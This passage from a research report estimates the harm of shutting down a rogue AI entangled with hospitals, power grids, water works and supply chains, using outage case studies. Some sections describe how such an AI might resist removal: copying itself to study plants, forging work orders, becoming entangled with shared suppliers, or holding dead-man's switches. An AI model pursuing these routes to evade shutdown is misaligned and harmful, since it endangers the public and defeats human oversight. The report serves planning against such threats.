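If what most attackers lack is experience with particular machinery, a model that has learned from manuals, engineering textbooks and maintenance questions can supply much of that knowledge. Kaspersky's researchers expect that the industrial problems companies now put to public AI models will eventually help attackers too. A rogue AI could also assign a separate copy of itself to study each plant, so learning how sites differ would take computing time instead of years of a specialist's career.

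The pace at which AI models are improving at hacking strengthens this argument. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate covers short, self-contained tasks, and AISI cautions that it doesn't measure how well the models would do against real, defended systems.

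Governments may also build AI to attack these systems. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states have reason to develop autonomous agents that target electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to disrupt civilian life gives them leverage. A state might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership or cuts it off from the internet. If such an agent escaped its owners' control, it could already have knowledge of infrastructure and a dead-man's switch. Unlike a tank or a drone, it could copy itself and would need no fuel or ammunition.

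In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar considered the final stage the weakest. In this stage, an agent decides for itself how to achieve its mission inside a messy real network. The Hugging Face attack suggests that agents have since improved at this, but it took place entirely in software, where an agent can try something, see the result within seconds and try again.

The opposing argument is that an AI can't overcome some physical limits remotely, however intelligent it is. Someone has to turn a valve by hand if it has no motor, and a pressure switch wired directly to a motor has no password to steal. An AI can study a plant's drawings, but they may be twenty years out of date, and each experiment on the real equipment could trip it or alert the staff. Experimenting in a simulation avoids that risk only to the extent that the simulation matches the real pipes and valves, which the AI has never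 seen.

A capable AI might try to get round these limits by persuading people to act for it. It could send a contractor a convincing work order, or tell an operator that a safety device was faulty. This might work for a single act of sabotage, but lasting control would require many people to keep following false instructions while their colleagues, customers and the police told them to stop. Robots that could do the physical work would help more, but the AI would first have to get them to the site and keep them working.

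Physical limits are therefore a stronger argument against lasting control than against disruption. An AI can cause an outage without turning every valve, and a hand-operated valve doesn't stop it from corrupting the software people use to decide when to turn it. The limits also vary from site to site. A utility that removes its hand valves and local gauges to save money gives up some of that protection, however capable AI becomes. Dubber and Lazar expect AI's hacking ability to keep growing but still recommend investing in non-digital backups, which would be pointless if a clever enough AI could defeat them all.

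## How hospitals fare without their computers

Nobody has yet switched off a hospital's computers to remove a rogue AI. Hospitals do lose their computers for other reasons, often because of ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money to restore them. In a 2023 draft of *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 74 ransomware attacks that hit 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. These outages are the best available evidence of how many patients would be in danger if officials closed a data centre that held both an AI and a hospital's records.

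### The first hour

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies of attacks on health services in 13 countries, along with 184 Reddit posts by patients and staff. The posts are unverified, but they cover practical details that formal studies tend to leave out.

When the network fails, bedside equipment mostly keeps working and surgeries already under way continue. Staff mainly lose the ability to look up information and to reach each other. Many hospitals run their telephones, pagers and door locks over the same network as their records. Some staff described patients dying while nobody could contact the right doctor. On wards where the call buttons had failed, nurses gave patients bells and whistles to use instead.

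During an outage, doctors can write medication orders on paper and pharmacists can fill them from the shelf, but they lose the software that checks each order against the patient's allergies and other drugs. One study in the review found that if staff missed an allergy at admission, ward staff were unlikely to catch it later. Intensive care is more vulnerable than most departments because its staff often rely on a computer to calculate doses.

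Managers may also ask ambulances to go elsewhere. In the first week of an attack, hospitals treated 26% fewer emergency patients who came by ambulance, according to McGlave and colleagues.

### The first day

By the afternoon, the laboratory is a bottleneck because staff have to label each sample by hand and carry or telephone each result back. One Reddit post described a four-hour delay for troponin, a blood test that helps diagnose heart attacks. Laboratory staff in another study reported more samples with the wrong name or case number.

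Staff also lose access to old images, so a radiologist can't compare a new scan with last year's. A spinal surgeon who can't view a scan in the operating theatre may operate at the wrong level of the spine. McGlave and colleagues found that hospitals' outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44% in the first week, more than revenue from any other type of outpatient service.

When a hospital loses its computers, it generally postpones much of its planned surgery and sometimes its radiotherapy, while births, emergency surgery and nursing continue slowly on paper. Some work stops for reasons few people would foresee. A hospital in Dax, France, cancelled operations because the system that recorded which instruments were sterile had gone down.

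### The following weeks

The length of an outage matters for cancer patients because radiotherapy is given in many small doses, and a long gap between them gives the tumour time to regrow. At one cancer centre in Straw and colleagues' review, visits for drug infusions initially fell by 63%. Where doctors could not access chemotherapy records, they had to reconstruct doses from memory.

A hospital can be disrupted without being attacked itself. According to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, after criminals attacked a company that stored radiotherapy data in the cloud, Yale New Haven Health had more than 200 cancer patients it could not treat for over a week, and it had to transfer them to other hospitals in the area.

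In McGlave and colleagues' data, patient numbers fell by 17 to 25% in the first week, depending on the department, and were back to normal within three weeks. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on a later outage, cites an average downtime of 24 days or more after a successful attack. The two figures come from different sets of hospitals, but they suggest that some hospitals learn to treat their usual number of patients before they get all their systems back.

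### Deaths among patients already in hospital

The strongest evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), the published version of the same study. It uses insurance claims from Medicare, the US public programme that mainly covers people over 65.

Comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading. Patients in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home, since people with minor problems leave sooner. The researchers measured the difference in death rates between these two groups at the attacked hospitals, then subtracted the same difference at similar, unattacked hospitals in the same state. They excluded nearby hospitals, which might have been taking in extra patients. As a check, they repeated the analysis with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group.

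Neprash and colleagues found that an attack raised the share of these patients who died in hospital by 1.27 percentage points with one comparison group and 1.40 with the other. The normal rate was about 3.7%, so deaths rose by roughly a third. The estimate barely changed when they adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and treatment, so it is less likely that the increase came from an unusually sick group of patients.

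The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The standard error on the lower estimate implies a plausible range of about 0.4 to 2.1 points. The 2023 draft put the increase at only 0.77 points with the same kind of comparison group, so the result also depends somewhat on how the researchers set up the analysis. The draft found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Perhaps some of the patients who died would have died within weeks anyway, or a real increase was too small to detect among the larger number of deaths over that period.

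Straw and colleagues cite the published paper's estimate of 69 to 76 total deaths among Medicare patients over six years. That is about one death per attack, or a little under one for every two hospitals. The estimate leaves out most younger patients and people whose ambulances were diverted from the attacked hospitals.

### Where the other patients go

In May 2021, ransomware disabled the records and imaging systems of four hospitals in San Diego County for about a month. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two nearby emergency departments that still had their computers. Ambulance arrivals there rose 35% compared with the month before, from 1,741 to 2,354. The median wait for a treatment room rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of people who left without seeing a clinician more than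 doubled, from 158 to 360.

The two departments nevertheless coped well with strokes. Confirmed cases rose from 22 to 47, but the median time from arrival to a brain scan was 18 minutes, compared with 19 before the attack.

Cardiac arrest patients seem to have fared worse during the attack. Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, looked at people whose hearts had stopped before they reached the same two hospitals. The number who survived with good brain function was 4 of 10 in the month before the attack, 1 of 22 during it, and 5 of 12 in the month afterwards. Longer ambulance journeys could explain the drop, but the researchers lacked complete data on journey times.

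The result depends on very few people. Four of the 22 patients left hospital alive, three of them with poor brain function. If those three had recovered well, the difference between the months could easily have been due to chance.

Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals across the country. But their estimate for the nearest neighbours was too imprecise to rule out an increase of almost one percentage point, which would be most of the effect they found at the attacked hospitals. Abouk and Powell's *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) found that emergency visits in California shifted temporarily from attacked hospitals to nearby ones.

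All these studies describe places where patients had somewhere else to go. If officials closed a cloud region that served every hospital in a county, the neighbouring hospitals would be working on paper too. Rural patients are already closer to having no alternative. Straw and colleagues cite research showing that the journey from an attacked hospital to the nearest unaffected one was four to seven times longer in the countryside than in cities.

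### One laboratory company in London

On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory services for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Doctors could not get the blood tests they needed, and local hospitals could not carry out transfusions and blood matching as usual, even though the hospitals' own computers had not been attacked. Other laboratories helped for about three months before Synnovis had taken back all of its hospital work, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*.

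According to The Independent, two hospital trusts cancelled more than 10,000 appointments, and health officials later confirmed that 170 patients had suffered harm. Manx Radio reported delays to 1,100 cancer treatments.

In June 2025, the trust that runs King's College Hospital announced that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) called it the first known case of health officials publicly confirming that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death.

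It took a year to establish that much about a single death, and other cases have been harder to settle. When a woman died in Germany in 2020 after ransomware forced her ambulance to go to a more distant hospital, prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her. Statistical studies can estimate how many extra people died but can't identify them. Investigators can find individual deaths like the one at King's, but only if somebody suspects the outage and looks into it. The one confirmed death for Synnovis is therefore a minimum, and the true number is probably higher.

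An AI that became entangled with such a supplier would affect many hospitals at once. Hospital managers might not know about the link, since it would appear on the supplier's network diagrams and not on their own.

### Outages that ended quickly

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and someone had to repair each affected machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet connections to detect ransomware. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that they saw disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%.

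The researchers judged 239 of the 1,098 services that went down to be directly relevant to patients, including records, imaging and fetal monitoring. More than half of the outages they timed ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than two days. The scans show which services stopped responding, but not whether anyone was harmed. Some hospitals may also have had workarounds that the scans couldn't detect.

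The WannaCry ransomware hit England's health service in May 2017. A researcher stopped its spread that evening by activating a kill switch in its code, but the disruption lasted about a week. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospital trusts admitted 6% fewer patients that week and that deaths in their emergency departments did not rise significantly.

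That finding is weaker than it sounds. A typical trust had only about 0.3 such deaths a day, and the study's margin of error was 0.1 either way. The study could therefore have missed about 20 extra deaths across the infected trusts. It also did not count deaths on the wards, so it would have missed any increase there.

WannaCry also disrupted 46 trusts that it never infected, because they shared systems with infected trusts or had disconnected their own as a precaution. Officials who isolate hospitals to protect them from a rogue AI should expect the isolation to cause some harm.

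### When the mains power fails

Losing the public electricity supply is more dangerous than losing the computer network, so hospitals keep generators, which typically take over essential circuits within about ten seconds. Batteries power equipment that can't tolerate any interruption until the generators start.

Generators usually power operating theatres, intensive care, alarms, emergency lighting and some of the lifts, but they may not power the kitchens, all the air conditioning or every scanner. American accreditors ask hospitals to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but don't require them to store enough fuel to last that long. After the first few days, a hospital depends on tanker deliveries.

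Generators can also fail. When Hurricane Sandy flooded part of Manhattan in 2012, NYU Langone Medical Center lost its backup power and had to evacuate more than 300 patients. Staff carried some of them down dark stairwells.

If officials cut a region's electricity to stop an AI, its data centres and the region's hospitals would both run on stored diesel. Officials would have to keep fuel deliveries going to the hospitals while blocking those to the data centres. An AI that could forge delivery orders might interfere with this.

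People who use medical devices at home have much less protection. A home ventilator may have a battery that lasts a few hours. An oxygen concentrator, which extracts oxygen from room air, often has none, so its user needs a cylinder as soon as the power goes off. Someone who does dialysis at home may be able to wait a day or two for treatment. In the United States, millions of people on Medicare use electrical medical equipment at home.

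During the 2003 blackout in New York, many people whose breathing equipment was failing called ambulances or went to emergency departments. A power cut therefore brings hospitals more patients just as they start to ration their own electricity. Advance warning helps people who rely on this equipment a great deal, because a health service with a list of their names can deliver oxygen cylinders or admit the most vulnerable before the power fails. The hospital would still need enough generator fuel to look after them.

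### Surprise and duration

Planned outages show what hospitals can do when they have time to prepare. Severance Hospital in Seoul, which has 2,462 beds, shut down its main information system for 90 minutes in August 2023 to replace its servers. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* that the hospital chose 2 a.m. on a Sunday, trained its staff, ran drills and gave doctors a read-only copy of the records. Doctors placed 22 orders through a substitute system, and staff took just under 19 minutes on average to complete each one.

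The outage was short and came at a quiet hour, so it reveals little about a shutdown lasting weeks. The substitute system also ran on Microsoft's cloud, so it would have been useless if officials had shut down that cloud to remove an AI. In a survey afterwards, only 11 of 93 staff thought they could always handle prescriptions on paper without looking up the instructions.

A planned disconnection should do less harm than an attack of the same length, for the same reasons that an orderly shutdown of the Gulf data centres would have done less harm than the drone strikes. After an attack, the hospital also has to find out what the criminals changed before it can trust its records. But officials can't safely turn the machines back on if the AI is still on them, so the hospital may have to wait for replacements.

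No study separates the effect of surprise from that of duration, but surprise probably accounts for much of the harm in the first week, and duration for most of what follows. Neprash and colleagues measured deaths among patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. With two days' notice, a hospital could print those patients' drug charts and allergies, postpone operations and perhaps move the sickest people elsewhere, which would probably prevent a good share of these deaths. Notice would do much less for a cancer patient who misses three weeks of radiotherapy, or for a hospital that has no laboratory all summer.

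At a little under one Medicare death for every two hospitals, the nine hospitals in the hypothetical case that opened this report would have roughly four deaths. Even if younger patients, a longer outage and the lack of unaffected neighbours made the true figure ten times higher, a week's preparation could avert at most 40 deaths. If the AI might cause a disaster that kills a million people, officials should shut it down at once unless they put the risk of that disaster during the week below 0.004%.

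An AI would be much better shielded if shutting it down took out the computers of every hospital in a country. The attacks between 2016 and 2021 hit about 4% of American hospitals, so the same arithmetic gives around 1,800 deaths if every hospital lost its computers at once, or 18,000 with the tenfold allowance. If preparation could prevent nearly all of those 18,000 deaths, waiting a week would be justified at any weekly risk below about 1.8%. For that much protection, an AI would have to be entangled with something nearly every hospital uses, such as a major cloud provider or a common records system.

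## How power, water and deliveries continue without their control systems

When a hospital loses its computers, ambulances can take patients to another hospital. A grid company or water utility seldom has a neighbour that can take over its customers, so its own staff have to keep the service going by hand. The protection an AI would gain from being in the control system depends largely on how well they can do this.

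How badly an electricity system is disrupted depends on what is lost. If dispatchers lose their control computers, the power can stay on, because power plants regulate their own speed and the relays that disconnect faulty lines work without the control room. A blackout is much worse for the public, but if the equipment is intact, engineers can often restart the grid within a day. Wrecked transformers or generators can take months or years to replace.

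Shutting down an AI in a control room would normally disable only the computers. If officials cut the public electricity supply to stop an AI, they would cause a blackout. Only sabotage would wreck the equipment, perhaps triggered by a dead-man's switch.

### Ukraine, December 2015

In 2015, attackers emailed infected Word and Excel files to employees of Ukrainian companies. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), they got into the office networks of three regional electricity companies more than six months before they cut the power. They stole passwords and used them to reach the control networks. Each company used different control software, so the attackers had to learn three systems. They had probably also tested their destructive code on their own equipment.

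At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December, the attackers took over the operators' workstations and began opening circuit breakers. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes operators watching the cursors move across their screens, unable to log back in because the attackers had changed their passwords. The attacks on the three companies began within half an hour of each other. The attackers disconnected at least 27 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers.

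The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They ruined the devices that carry commands from the control room to the substations, so that operators who regained their workstations still couldn't close the breakers remotely. They wiped computers and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls. At one company they cut off the control centre's backup power.

Crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and most places had power again in less than six hours. The day was unusually mild for December, and hospitals had generators. No deaths were reported. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's overall power system as low.

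The control systems took much longer to recover than the electricity supply did. The hardest-hit companies operated manually for months because they didn't trust their networks enough to resume normal operation.

This is the best evidence that a grid company can manage for a long time without its control computers. But these were regional companies that deliver power to homes and businesses, and their staff were used to power cuts. They also still had manual switches and enough people to operate them. A company that has cut its field crews because the computers made them seem unnecessary might do much worse.

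### Kyiv, December 2016

A year later, attackers hit a high-voltage substation outside Kyiv. Slowik (2018) concludes in *Anatomy of an attack* that they may have got into the office network as early as January 2016 and were there by October at the latest. They entered the control network at the start of December. This time they used malware that could operate the breakers by itself.

Parts of Kyiv and the surrounding region lost power just before midnight on 17 December 2016. The loss equalled about a fifth of the city's electricity use at that hour, according to UNIAN's *Ukraine power cut was cyberattack*. The head of Ukrenergo, the national grid company, wrote that staff had switched the equipment to manual control and begun restoring power 30 minutes later. Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016) quotes him as saying everyone had power again within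 75 minutes.

The attackers spent between two months and a year preparing an outage that lasted just over an hour. A capable AI might prepare much faster, but faster preparation wouldn't slow down the operators working the manual switches.

Dragos argues that the attackers wanted more than a short blackout. They also tried, but failed, to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. If they had succeeded, crews hurrying to restore power might have done so without that protection, and a fault could have destroyed equipment.

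If it had succeeded, manual switching might not have been enough. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported in 2024 that companies waited 80 to 210 weeks for delivery of large transformers. Grid companies keep some spares and can often route power around a damaged site. After gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013, repairs took 27 days, but the grid company avoided a major blackout by bringing in power from elsewhere.

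An attacker would therefore have to destroy equipment at many important sites at once to cause an outage lasting months. Ukraine has since come closer to this, though mainly because of missiles. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) recounts how the Russian military hacking group Sandworm tripped breakers at Ukrainian substations in October 2022, at the same time as a mass missile strike. Crews can close a tripped breaker by hand within minutes of reaching it, but they can't fix a burned transformer that way.

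A dead-man's switch that only opened breakers would be a weak shield for a rogue AI if crews were available to close them again. A switch that could destroy many large transformers would shield the AI far better but be much harder to build, since the AI would have to defeat the protection at each site without anyone noticing.

### Restarting a grid from nothing

After a total blackout, most power plants can't restart on their own because they need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls. Engineers begin with black-start plants, which Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources* defines as plants that can start without support from the grid or keep running while disconnected from it. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this because a battery or a small diesel engine may provide enough power to open the water gates.

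The black-start plant sends power along a single line to a larger plant, which uses it to start its own machinery. Operators then reconnect customers in small blocks, because each block slows the generators a little and too large a block could trip them and cause another blackout. After a long outage, a block may also draw more power than usual, because all its fridges and heaters switch on together.

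The plants and customers connected so far form an electrical island. Engineers usually build several islands at the same time and then join them into one grid. Before they connect two islands, they have to match the voltage, frequency and timing of the alternating current, since a bad match can damage generators.

Grid operators normally use control computers to help them do all this. FERC and NERC (2017) asked eight American operators whether they could restart their grids without these computers. All eight said they could, but that it would take longer and need many more people. Crews would have to travel to substations, read the instruments, operate the switches and report back. Staff at the power plants could control the frequency from there. Operators would also lose the software that predicts whether the grid could survive another failure, but they don't need it in the early stages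 of a restart.

The findings are encouraging, but the investigators chose experienced operators they considered competent and reviewed their plans without switching anything off to test them. They warned that a slow restart could outlast the backup batteries at substations, and recommended that operators plan for longer outages.

The operators would most need a way to talk to each other. They expected ordinary mobile networks to be overloaded, and some doubted that satellite phones would have enough capacity. Most preferred to own their communications equipment, such as private radio systems for field crews. If officials shut down public networks to isolate an AI, they could take away the telephones that crews need to restart the grid.

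An unresolved cyberattack would slow the restart further. If operators weren't sure they had removed the cause of the blackout, they might keep the islands separate so that a second failure wouldn't spread to all of them. They would probably be just as cautious if a rogue AI might still have access to the controls. Customers in each island could have power, but an island that lost a plant couldn't draw power from the others.

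### Ten hours without power in Spain and Portugal

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. The collapse took 27 seconds from the first power plant failures, according to a preliminary chronology by ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission grid operators. The final investigation was complete in March 2026. Its summary, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including gaps in voltage control. Voltage rose quickly, generators disconnected, and the disconnections spread. The summary does not list a cyberattack as a cause.

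Spain got help from its neighbours. A line from France was live again 11 minutes after the collapse, and the connection with Morocco followed at 1:04 p.m. By about 1:30 p.m. several Spanish hydroelectric plants had started without outside power.

Portugal borders only Spain, so it had to begin restoring power alone. Its two black-start plants, which can start without power from the grid, failed on their first attempts and succeeded at 4:11 and 5:26 p.m., creating two separate sections of working grid. Restoration sped up after engineers restored a line from Spain at 6:36 p.m. They finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that 99.95% of demand was back by 7 a.m.

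If officials blacked out a whole continent to stop an AI, every country would be in Portugal's position, with no working neighbour to help it restart its grid. Officials might have to consider such a wide blackout only if the AI had spread across borders.

The official toll was eight deaths, half of them involving fires or fumes of the kind that occur when people improvise light, heat or power at home. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for deaths that nobody had linked to the blackout. They used records from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how many people would have died that week without the blackout, allowing for factors such as temperature, public holidays and COVID-19.

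Spain had an estimated 167 more deaths than expected over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Nearly all of the increase came in the two days after the blackout, and women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of it. Portugal had no clear increase. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier given a similar estimate of 147 extra deaths in Spain, but its range of −35 to 330 included zero. Both teams counted the same deaths, so their agreement supports the method more than the number.

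Over the full week, the estimated increase in Spain fell to 72 deaths, and its range also included zero. Some of the people who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway. Weekly deaths may also normally vary too much for an increase of this size to stand out.

On the three-day estimate, the blackout killed just under four people per million in mainland Spain. That toll is small compared with the disasters people fear from a rogue AI. But ten hours without public electricity probably wouldn't stop a rogue AI, because data centres commonly store enough diesel for a day or more. Officials might have to keep the power off for days to stop it.

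### Up to four days without power in Texas

The Texas outages of February 2021 give a better idea of what several days without power would do. The grid's control computers worked and operators could see what was happening, but they didn't have enough electricity to distribute. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was out of service, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). That was nearly half of the highest winter demand the state's grid had ever served.

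The main cause of the Texas blackouts was frozen equipment at power plants. The second was frozen gas wells and processing sites, which cut the fuel supply. Fox Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* notes that most of the equipment that failed was rated for the temperatures it met. Some gas sites also stopped because grid companies had cut off their electricity, which further reduced the fuel supply to power plants. Officials who cut a region's power to stop an AI could make the same mistake if they don't know which sites keep the grid running.

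The grid operator ordered cuts of 20,000 megawatts to prevent a total collapse. It planned to rotate the cuts among areas, but the shortage was too large for that to work everywhere. FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* (2021) states that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days.

The Texas grid operator said the state came within four minutes and 37 seconds of a total blackout. Restarting the grid might then have been very slow. The Wall Street Journal later reported that nine of the state's 13 main black-start plants had run into trouble at some point during the storm. A 2018 federal study had found that nine American utilities had enough black-start plants, but such plants can't restart a grid if the storm that blacked it out also froze them or left them without fuel.

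American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* puts the death toll at more than 200, with some estimates as high as 700. The state health department's final count was 246 deaths, about two-thirds of them from the cold. Some of these people would have died even with the power on, for example in road accidents on ice.

If 4.5 million people lost power, the state's count implies about 55 deaths per million, compared with fewer than four in Spain. Other accounts give the 4.5 million as homes and businesses, which would make the rate closer to 20. Both rates are several times Spain's, and the length of the outage and the cold probably both contributed. At these rates, a similar winter blackout in a country the size of Spain would kill roughly 900 to 2,500 people, though this estimate is crude because Spanish homes and winters differ from Texan ones.

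Cutting off an AI's electricity would therefore kill many more people than removing it from a grid company's control room. In Ukraine, losing the control computers left people without power for a few hours and crews with months of extra work.

### Water by hand

A water tower stores water and pressurises it. Every 10 metres of height adds about one bar of pressure at the tap, so a tower 40 metres high can supply a low building without a pump running. If a town's control room failed completely, people would still have water until the tower ran out.

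A typical water tower stores roughly a day's supply. For example, if a town uses 80 cubic metres an hour, a full 2,000-cubic-metre tower lasts 25 hours without refilling, or 50 hours if residents halve their use. Tall buildings have less time because the pumps that lift water to their upper floors stop as soon as the power fails.

If the local controllers fail along with the control room, staff have to work the pumps by hand, which is simple at one water tower but difficult across a city. Suppose a city has 300 unstaffed pumping stations and reservoirs that each need a visit every four hours. If a crew can visit two sites an hour, the city needs about 38 crews on duty day and night. Few utilities have that many people to spare, although they could visit the steadiest sites less often.

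Pressure also keeps the water clean. Buried pipes leak, and water flows out of them while the pressure inside is higher than outside. If the pressure falls far enough, dirty groundwater can seep in. This is one reason utilities tell people to boil their water after a loss of pressure, even if the treatment plant is working normally. During the Texas freeze, power cuts, frozen equipment and burst pipes disrupted the water supply of more than 14 million people.

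Treatment is harder to run by hand than pumping. A dosing pump adds chlorine to kill germs, and an automatic controller adjusts the dose as the flow of water changes. Without the controller, an operator can set the dose with a dial on the pump and test a sample with a handheld meter. This is easier if the plant runs at a constant rate and the water tower absorbs changes in demand, because the dose can then stay steady.

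American rules give some idea of how long regulators think manual testing is safe. If the continuous chlorine monitor breaks down at a plant that draws on rivers or lakes, staff may take samples by hand every four hours instead, but for no more than five working days. Many small waterworks routinely test by hand.

Poorly disinfected water can kill people, though not immediately. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well in Walkerton, Ontario. The operators weren't adding enough chlorine and had been recording false readings. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. The contamination probably entered the well around 12 May, and the first death came ten days later. Staff running a waterworks without computers would therefore have some time to find a dosing mistake, if they tested the water honestly.

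### Waterworks that disconnected and kept going

In September 2024, Arkansas City, Kansas, a city of about 12,000 people, discovered a cyberattack on its water treatment plant and switched the plant to manual operation. City officials reported that the water stayed safe and the supply was not interrupted.

A month later American Water, which supplies more than 14 million people across the United States, found intruders in its computer networks. It disconnected some of its systems and stopped sending bills for a time, but said the intrusion hadn't affected any of its water or wastewater plants. This shows that a very large water company can do without part of its office network, but American Water didn't have to run hundreds of plants by hand, so the incident isn't evidence that it could.

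A smaller attack had a worse outcome. In December 2023, hackers disabled the controller of a pump serving part of rural County Mayo, Ireland, and about 180 households had no water for two days. A small private water scheme may have only one pump and nobody on duty who can quickly bypass the controls.

How well a waterworks would cope therefore depends less on its size than on whether staff can get to the equipment, whether the equipment has a manual setting, and whether someone has used that setting recently. An AI that controlled a well-staffed waterworks would gain little protection against shutdown. If it controlled a hundred small ones that shared a single travelling engineer, officials might need several days to prepare before they could safely remove the AI.

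### How Maersk rebuilt its network

Deliveries depend on records more than on machinery. Ships and lorries can run without the company's computers, but somebody has to know what they are carrying and where it should go.

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It made the computers it reached unusable, and paying the ransom would not have restored them. One victim was the Danish shipping company Maersk, which carried close to a fifth of the world's container traffic. Andy Greenberg's Wired article *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) describes Maersk's recovery.

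Maersk's ships kept sailing because the malware hadn't infected their onboard computers. But on land, 17 of the company's 76 terminals had lost the files listing each ship's cargo. Lorries queued outside gates that wouldn't open. Customers couldn't book new shipments online for days, so staff took orders through personal email accounts and WhatsApp.

Maersk had backups of most of its servers, between three and seven days old. It had no backup of its domain controllers, the servers that store the network's layout and control who can log in. Its roughly 150 domain controllers were supposed to serve as copies of one another, but the malware had wiped nearly all of them at once. One survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who carried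 it to England.

The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, a job that would normally take six months. He said the volume of goods fell by only 20% during that time, with people handling the rest by hand. That figure is the company's own, and because it is an average, it understates the effect on some customers, such as those whose medicines were in a container that nobody could find.

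Maersk could also rebuild quickly because it knew that malware had caused the damage and that its old data was safe. After removing a rogue AI, a company might have to check whether its backups contained stolen passwords or helper programs that would let the AI return. If the AI had been inside the company's network for six months, as the attackers in Ukraine had been in their targets' networks, a week-old backup might be no safer than the live system.

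### Food and blood

United Natural Foods, an American food wholesaler, supplies more than 30,000 shops and other customers and is the main supplier of Whole Foods supermarkets. On 5 June 2025, it found intruders in its network and shut its systems down. Some shop shelves were empty within days. The company took and filled orders by other means where it could, and by 26 June it had restored its electronic ordering and invoicing. It estimated that the attack reduced its sales by $350 million to $400 million.

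Shoppers could go elsewhere, many shops had other suppliers, and the warehouses were still full. If a warehouse loses its records, staff can count the stock and shops can telephone their orders. Staff then compare the paper records with the last backup and enter what has changed. This is slow, but it doesn't require restoring the old computer system. Improvising is harder in an automated warehouse, because people may not be able to reach goods that robots normally fetch.

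Stocks of food and medicine determine how long people can manage without deliveries. Supermarkets usually hold a few days' worth of fresh food and more of everything else, and most homes have some food. People can survive for weeks on a poor diet, so if deliveries stopped, the first deaths would more likely come from a lack of medicines or infant formula than from hunger. Many people who take regular medicines have several weeks' supply at home, but someone with type 1 diabetes who runs out of insulin can become dangerously ill within a day or two.

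Delays in supplying blood are especially dangerous because hospitals need it urgently and some of it doesn't keep for long. Platelets, which help blood to clot, last only five to seven days. In late July 2024, ransomware struck OneBlood, a non-profit that supplies blood to hospitals in the south-eastern United States. Staff kept collecting and distributing blood but had to label it by hand, which was much slower. OneBlood asked more than 250 hospitals to follow their plans for severe blood shortages, and blood centres elsewhere in the country sent supplies. OneBlood's main software was working again after a little over a week.

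In each of these cases, other companies were unaffected and could fill part of the gap. If every distributor planned its deliveries with the same AI model and the developer withdrew that model everywhere, no distributor would be unaffected. They could all go back to older methods, but they would be competing for the same drivers, telephone lines and spare stock. Gruetzemacher lists food supply, pharmaceutical supply chains and spare capacity in the power system among the priorities for limiting the harm of a large shutdown.

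The services also depend on one another. A waterworks may have a few weeks' supply of chlorine, so it can get through a short interruption in deliveries, but a hospital running on generators would need more fuel within days.

### Comparing the four services

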